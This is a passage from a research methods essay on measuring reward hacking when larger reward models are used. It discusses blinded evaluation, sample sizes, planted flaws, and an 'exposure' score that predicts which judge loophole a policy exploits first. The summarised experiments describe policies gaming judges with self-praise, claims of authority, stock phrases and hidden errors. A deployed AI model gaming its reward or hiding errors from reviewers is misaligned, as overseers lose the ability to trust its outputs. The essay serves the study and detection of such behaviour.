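People accept 32.5% of wrong answers before training and 57.5% afterward because the mix of errors has changed; neither type has become harder to spot. Undetected errors fell from 13% to 11.5% of all answers, but this total hides a rise from 7% to 10.5% in those from overlooked conditions, because those from arithmetic slips fell from 6% to 1%. Without the counts from before training, researchers might conclude that the policy had learned a new way to mislead people.

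### Matching the amount of optimization

A larger reward model can look safer just because the policy has not moved as far. Researchers should therefore save the policy at regular intervals and compare runs in two ways.

Researchers can compare runs at the same KL divergence, which shows how much harm results from moving the policy a given distance, or at the same gain in proxy score, which shows how much harm accompanies a given apparent improvement. The second comparison is closer to what a developer sees, but it requires a common scale for scores from different reward models. With Bradley–Terry models, researchers could compare policies at the point where each reward model gives the new answers a 75% chance of beating the old ones, a lead of about 1.1 points.

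Comparing the reward models at equal KL divergence can give a different result from comparing them at equal score gain. Suppose that at a KL divergence of 10, the small reward model's score has risen by 2 points and undetected errors are at 12%, while the large one's score has risen by 1 point and undetected errors are at 8%. The large reward model looks better. But if its score has also risen by 2 points by a KL divergence of 25, and undetected errors have reached 13% by then, it has only delayed the errors.

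In Wang's experiment, the two measures of optimization, training steps and KL divergence, roughly agreed. The small policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached a moderate level of hacking 2.6 times sooner in training steps, and 2.3 times sooner in KL divergence, than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. However, only two of the four runs with the larger judge had usable KL records, so future experiments should log KL divergence from the start.

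### Blinded evaluators with different amounts of time and help

Evaluators shouldn't know which reward model an answer comes from, or whether it comes from a control run. They also shouldn't see the same question twice, because they may judge more accurately the second time. Wen and colleagues took this second precaution.

Researchers should randomly assign answers to different levels of checking, such as three minutes alone, thirty minutes alone, and thirty minutes with search tools and model-written critiques. If a larger reward model increases undetected errors at three minutes but reduces them at thirty, the errors are hidden only from hurried readers. Even a generous time limit doesn't guarantee careful checking. Contractors in the bug-finding study by McAleese and colleagues took a median of 50 minutes per task and still missed many bugs that the researchers had inserted, sometimes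 because they lacked background knowledge.

Researchers need to run the unassisted condition alongside the assisted ones. Jain and colleagues repeated their unassisted baseline when they tested nine forms of assistance, because ratings can vary with the time of day or week and people improve with practice. Researchers should also record how often evaluators reject correct answers, because a useless evaluator who rejects everything would still have a false positive rate of zero.

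Question difficulty can also confound the comparison. If a larger reward model helps the policy solve the easy problems, the remaining errors are on hard problems, which people probably find harder to check. To find out whether the errors themselves became more convincing, researchers should measure the acceptance rate on only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. But they need the acceptance rate for all wrong answers to calculate the undetected error rate, so they should report both rates.

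People also miss things more often when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory miss rates of 40% or more when the target appears in at most 10% of trials. In the worked example, errors are half as common with the large reward model, so evaluators might become less alert and accept a larger share of them even if the errors are no subtler.

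Two versions of the human test would separate these effects. In the first, half of the answers from every condition are wrong, so a difference in acceptance can't come from errors being rarer in one condition. In the second, evaluators see errors at their natural frequency, as users would. The first version helps explain the undetected error rate that matters in practice, which the second measures.

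### How many wrong answers the study needs

To compare two acceptance rates, p and q, researchers need roughly

n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

wrong answers per condition. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For rates of 30% and 40%, this is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350. Telling 30% from 35% would take nearly 1,400.

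If 20% of a policy's answers are wrong, researchers must generate about 1,750 answers to find 350 wrong ones. This takes little effort because they can sort the answers with an answer key. Human evaluation takes much more work, because each condition needs about 700 verdicts, split equally between right and wrong answers, or 35 hours at three minutes each. Three reward model sizes, two policy sizes and two sets of labels make 12 conditions, which would take about 420 hours before adding controls or longer time limits. The whole human study by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours.

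A plan that takes less time is to use the answer key in every condition and human evaluators only for the smallest and largest reward models, each tested with the smallest and largest policies. On one set of labels, the human evaluation would take about 140 hours. The answer key would still show whether the true error rate changes smoothly across the intermediate sizes.

These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same evaluator or on the same problem tend to be similar. Having every evaluator judge answers from every condition removes much of this difficulty, but not the variation between training runs, which can produce different exploits by chance. Each condition therefore needs several runs, no matter how many verdicts are collected on each one.

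Residue requires a different kind of test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Researchers have to decide in advance how small a change counts as no change. In the residue example, with 350 wrong answers per condition and precisely measured error rates, the 95% interval for the change in undetected errors would extend about 2.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to distinguish residue from the removal and displacement in the example, but too wide to distinguish it from a one-point rise.

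### Planted flaws of graded visibility

Researchers can look for blind spots with less effort by planting flaws. They insert one mistake into a correct answer and keep the original for comparison. They then measure how often people notice the mistake and how often the reward model scores the flawed copy below the original.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used four kinds of planted error: invented facts, reversed logic, overstated claims and omitted qualifications. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, rated their subtlety from 1 to 5, and tried again up to three times if a flaw scored below 4. The final 2,092 answers averaged 3.82 for subtlety.

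Seven language models then judged the pairs, and some with higher overall accuracy were worse at spotting omissions. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 89.7%, compared with 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But it chose correctly in only 59.2% of the pairs with omissions, 11.3 points below Haiku. The subset consisted of items that at least one judge had got wrong, which could distort such comparisons. On another subset, built without reference to the judges' mistakes, the two judges best at spotting omissions were still among the bottom three overall.

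A rating by GPT-4o is weak evidence of what people notice, so a separate group of people should grade how visible each flaw is. A flaw might count as easy if 90% of them catch it, medium if 60% do and hard if 20% do. Graded flaws could also come from Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, where the model they rewarded for misleading its verifier made subtler mistakes in later rounds.

Researchers could use these grades to test reward models before training any policy. Suppose a small reward model ranks the flawed copy lower in 80% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. If a larger model reaches 97% and 85%, it has learned to penalize errors that most people miss, which is evidence for removal. If it reaches 97% and 55%, it has improved only on errors people could already see, which makes residue or displacement more likely.

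The unaltered copy guards against a scorer that flags everything. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a judge gets credit for catching a flaw only if it flags the altered step and not the original one. Under this rule, the four judges tested caught at most about a third of the planted conceptual errors.

Planted flaws also need to be real flaws, because a flaw that nobody notices may be subtle or may not matter. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts mistakes into the designs of published machine learning experiments. Human reviewers first choose the sounder of two designs without knowing which one contains the planted flaw. They then see the flaw and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid.

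Planted targets can also change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T appeared in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, followed by feedback, made students better at finding it in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Airport security similarly projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

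Checking an argument is a different task from finding a letter, but the same effect could occur. If most of the planted errors are arithmetic slips, evaluators may look harder for slips and miss places where an argument overlooks a condition. Every experimental condition should therefore contain the same planted errors, and some evaluators should see none.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in the scorer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tested four such biases on two tasks, training a 4-billion-parameter policy for each of the eight combinations. The policy exploited the bias in six of them. On the instruction-following task, it began to exploit the bias toward certain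 words around step 116 and the bias toward self-praise around step 478. Policies tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature accompanied good answers early in training.

In the other two cases, the policy never exploited the bias during training. The researchers suspect that it too rarely produced the features the reward model favored, which were blessing phrases in one task and a particular format in the other. A flaw in a reward model may do no harm if the policy never encounters it, so a list of flaws doesn't show which ones will cause harm.

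### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict this before training. For each loophole, they calculated

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the loophole × judge's false positive rate for it

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training, with 256 answers per step. A loophole that the policy never uses has zero exposure, even if the judge always accepts it.

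The judges compared a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer, but many also accepted nonsense. Across 471 problems, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer was correct.

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, used any of these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 initial answers. The researchers therefore taught it the patterns by inserting each one into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of its fine-tuning examples, and rotated these percentages between runs. This let them vary how often the policy used a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

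They then trained the policy for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs. Three were controls without inserted patterns, and the other 33 gave 462 combinations of run and pattern. They recorded an exploitation event when the share of test answers that used a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. There were 14 events, in 12 of the runs.

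In all 12 cases, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first one exploited. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in 6 cases, and the pattern the policy used most often was exploited first in 2. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false positive rate from the judge 93.7% of the time.

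Six further runs tested the idea with only two inserted patterns each. In one run, the policy claimed authority for its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted this in 61% of cases, for an exposure of 3.33. The policy gave an empty explanation of why its answer was right 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted this in 90% of cases, for an exposure of 1.35. As predicted, the policy exploited the claim of authority first. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, and did so within a time window that the researchers had recorded before training.

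Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next winner in only three. In the fourth, exposure wrongly predicted text that imitated a system message. The judge accepted this text 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. The pattern therefore brought almost no advantage under the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards an answer only for scoring better than other answers to the same problem.

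No pattern took hold on easy problems, even at exposures of up to 9.4, because ordinary correct answers already earned the reward and an exploit gained little over them. A refined score that accounts for this separated exploited from unexploited patterns better, but it also missed the fourth blocked run.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure started at 0.89 to 1.46. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, and this difference determined which pattern won once the first filled most of the answers. An audit done before training would need updating as the policy changes.

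The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on a judge's size. The smallest judge, a half-billion-parameter model trained specifically to check answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The largest, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, accepted a lone brace on 84.7%. Their training differed greatly, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

A human reader would easily spot all of these exploits, and the researchers knew about them in advance. The method hasn't been tested on fluent mistakes like those in Wang's experiment, or on a policy larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers could extend the audit by also measuring how often people accept each kind of error. Suppose a policy makes a visible error in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, and it makes a subtle error in 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 50% of the time. The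 visible error's exposure, its frequency multiplied by its acceptance rate, is 2.4 times the subtle error's, so it would probably spread first. If a larger reward model penalizes only the visible error, the subtle one would probably spread next.

In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the original winner, another pattern took over, and the first event came only 10 and 20 steps later than before. This suggests that displacement can happen quickly. Blocking one pattern by a rule is a much narrower change than enlarging a reward model, which may close many loopholes at once. Still, running the same test with subtle errors would address displacement directly.

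### Choosing an independent reference

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another reference. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed why a bigger reward model trained on the same data is a poor reference. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

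The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples but disagreed about optimized answers. When two reward models built on different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time, at every size. Reward models built on the same pretrained model agreed more often and overrated each other's top choices.

Averaging five reward models helped, especially when their pretraining differed. On a summarization task using best-of-n and the largest reward models, a reference model rated the selected summaries above the original policy's 90% of the time with averaging and 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. But averaging couldn't correct mistakes that all five shared. On a test of helpfulness, the share of answers that were lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50% after reinforcement learning.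 Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues graded the results with two reference models. One was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, and the other was PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. PaLM 2's grades showed more reward hacking, probably because the T5 reference had learned some of the reward models' mistakes from the shared data.

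A later test used judges from different model families and still ended in reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics and rewarded it with the average verdict of four models: the policy itself and one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted. When the policy was its own only judge, showing it the correct answer on 1% of training problems largely prevented the collapse.

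Using the best available models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between frontier models' errors and small open models' errors was only 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of a cheaper, faster kind of automated judge.

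A panel of judges can be more independent without being more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open models carried as much information as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. The mixed panel may be better for finding shared blind spots, even if the smaller panel gives better verdicts.

No amount of agreement among judges can rule out an error they all share. If three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that in general it is impossible to detect a shared error from the judges' scores without outside information or further assumptions.

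The outside reference may also be noisy. If researchers subtract the reference's score from every judge's score, any mistake in the reference looks like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors can correct for this, and recommend references that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. For the human study, the answer key and expert readers would be a sensible pair. Neither should contribute to the reward, or the policy could learn to exploit it too.

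Comparing how scores change during training can help when a reference judge has a constant bias. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a training judge and a stronger judge from another family score the same answers every 20 training steps. If one judge always scores half a point too high, its whole curve shifts by half a point, but the gap between the curves doesn't grow. A widening gap is therefore a warning sign. A steady gap doesn't prove safety, because a policy that learned to fool both judges equally would keep the gap constant while quality fell.

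### What each result would mean

The table lists possible results of replacing a small reward model with a larger one, assuming that an answer key determines the true error rate and that each condition includes several training runs.

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Detected and undetected errors both fall, at matched KL divergence and at matched proxy gain | Removal, for these tasks and evaluators |
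| Detected errors fall, and undetected errors change by less than a small margin set in advance | Residue |
| Detected errors fall and undetected errors rise, but not in the control rewarded for correctness | Displacement, with the reward model as the likely cause |
| Undetected errors rise equally in the control | Training makes answers harder to check even when the reward is correct |
| Undetected errors rise with three minutes of checking but fall with thirty | Errors are hidden only from hurried evaluators |
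| Undetected errors fall only with corrected labels | Scale helps if the labels are good |
| Undetected errors fall at matched KL divergence but not at matched proxy gain | The larger reward model may only delay the problem |
| People accept a larger share of wrong answers, but nobody measured the true error rate | Undecided: all three outcomes are possible |
| The remaining errors are subtler on average | Undecided: the obvious errors may simply have fallen faster |
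| A reference judge gives higher scores, with no answer key or human check | Undecided: the answers may be better, or the judge may be wrong |
| Undetected errors show no significant change, but the interval is wide | Undecided: the study was too small to establish residue |
| No policy overoptimizes against either reward model | Undecided: the optimization may have been too weak |
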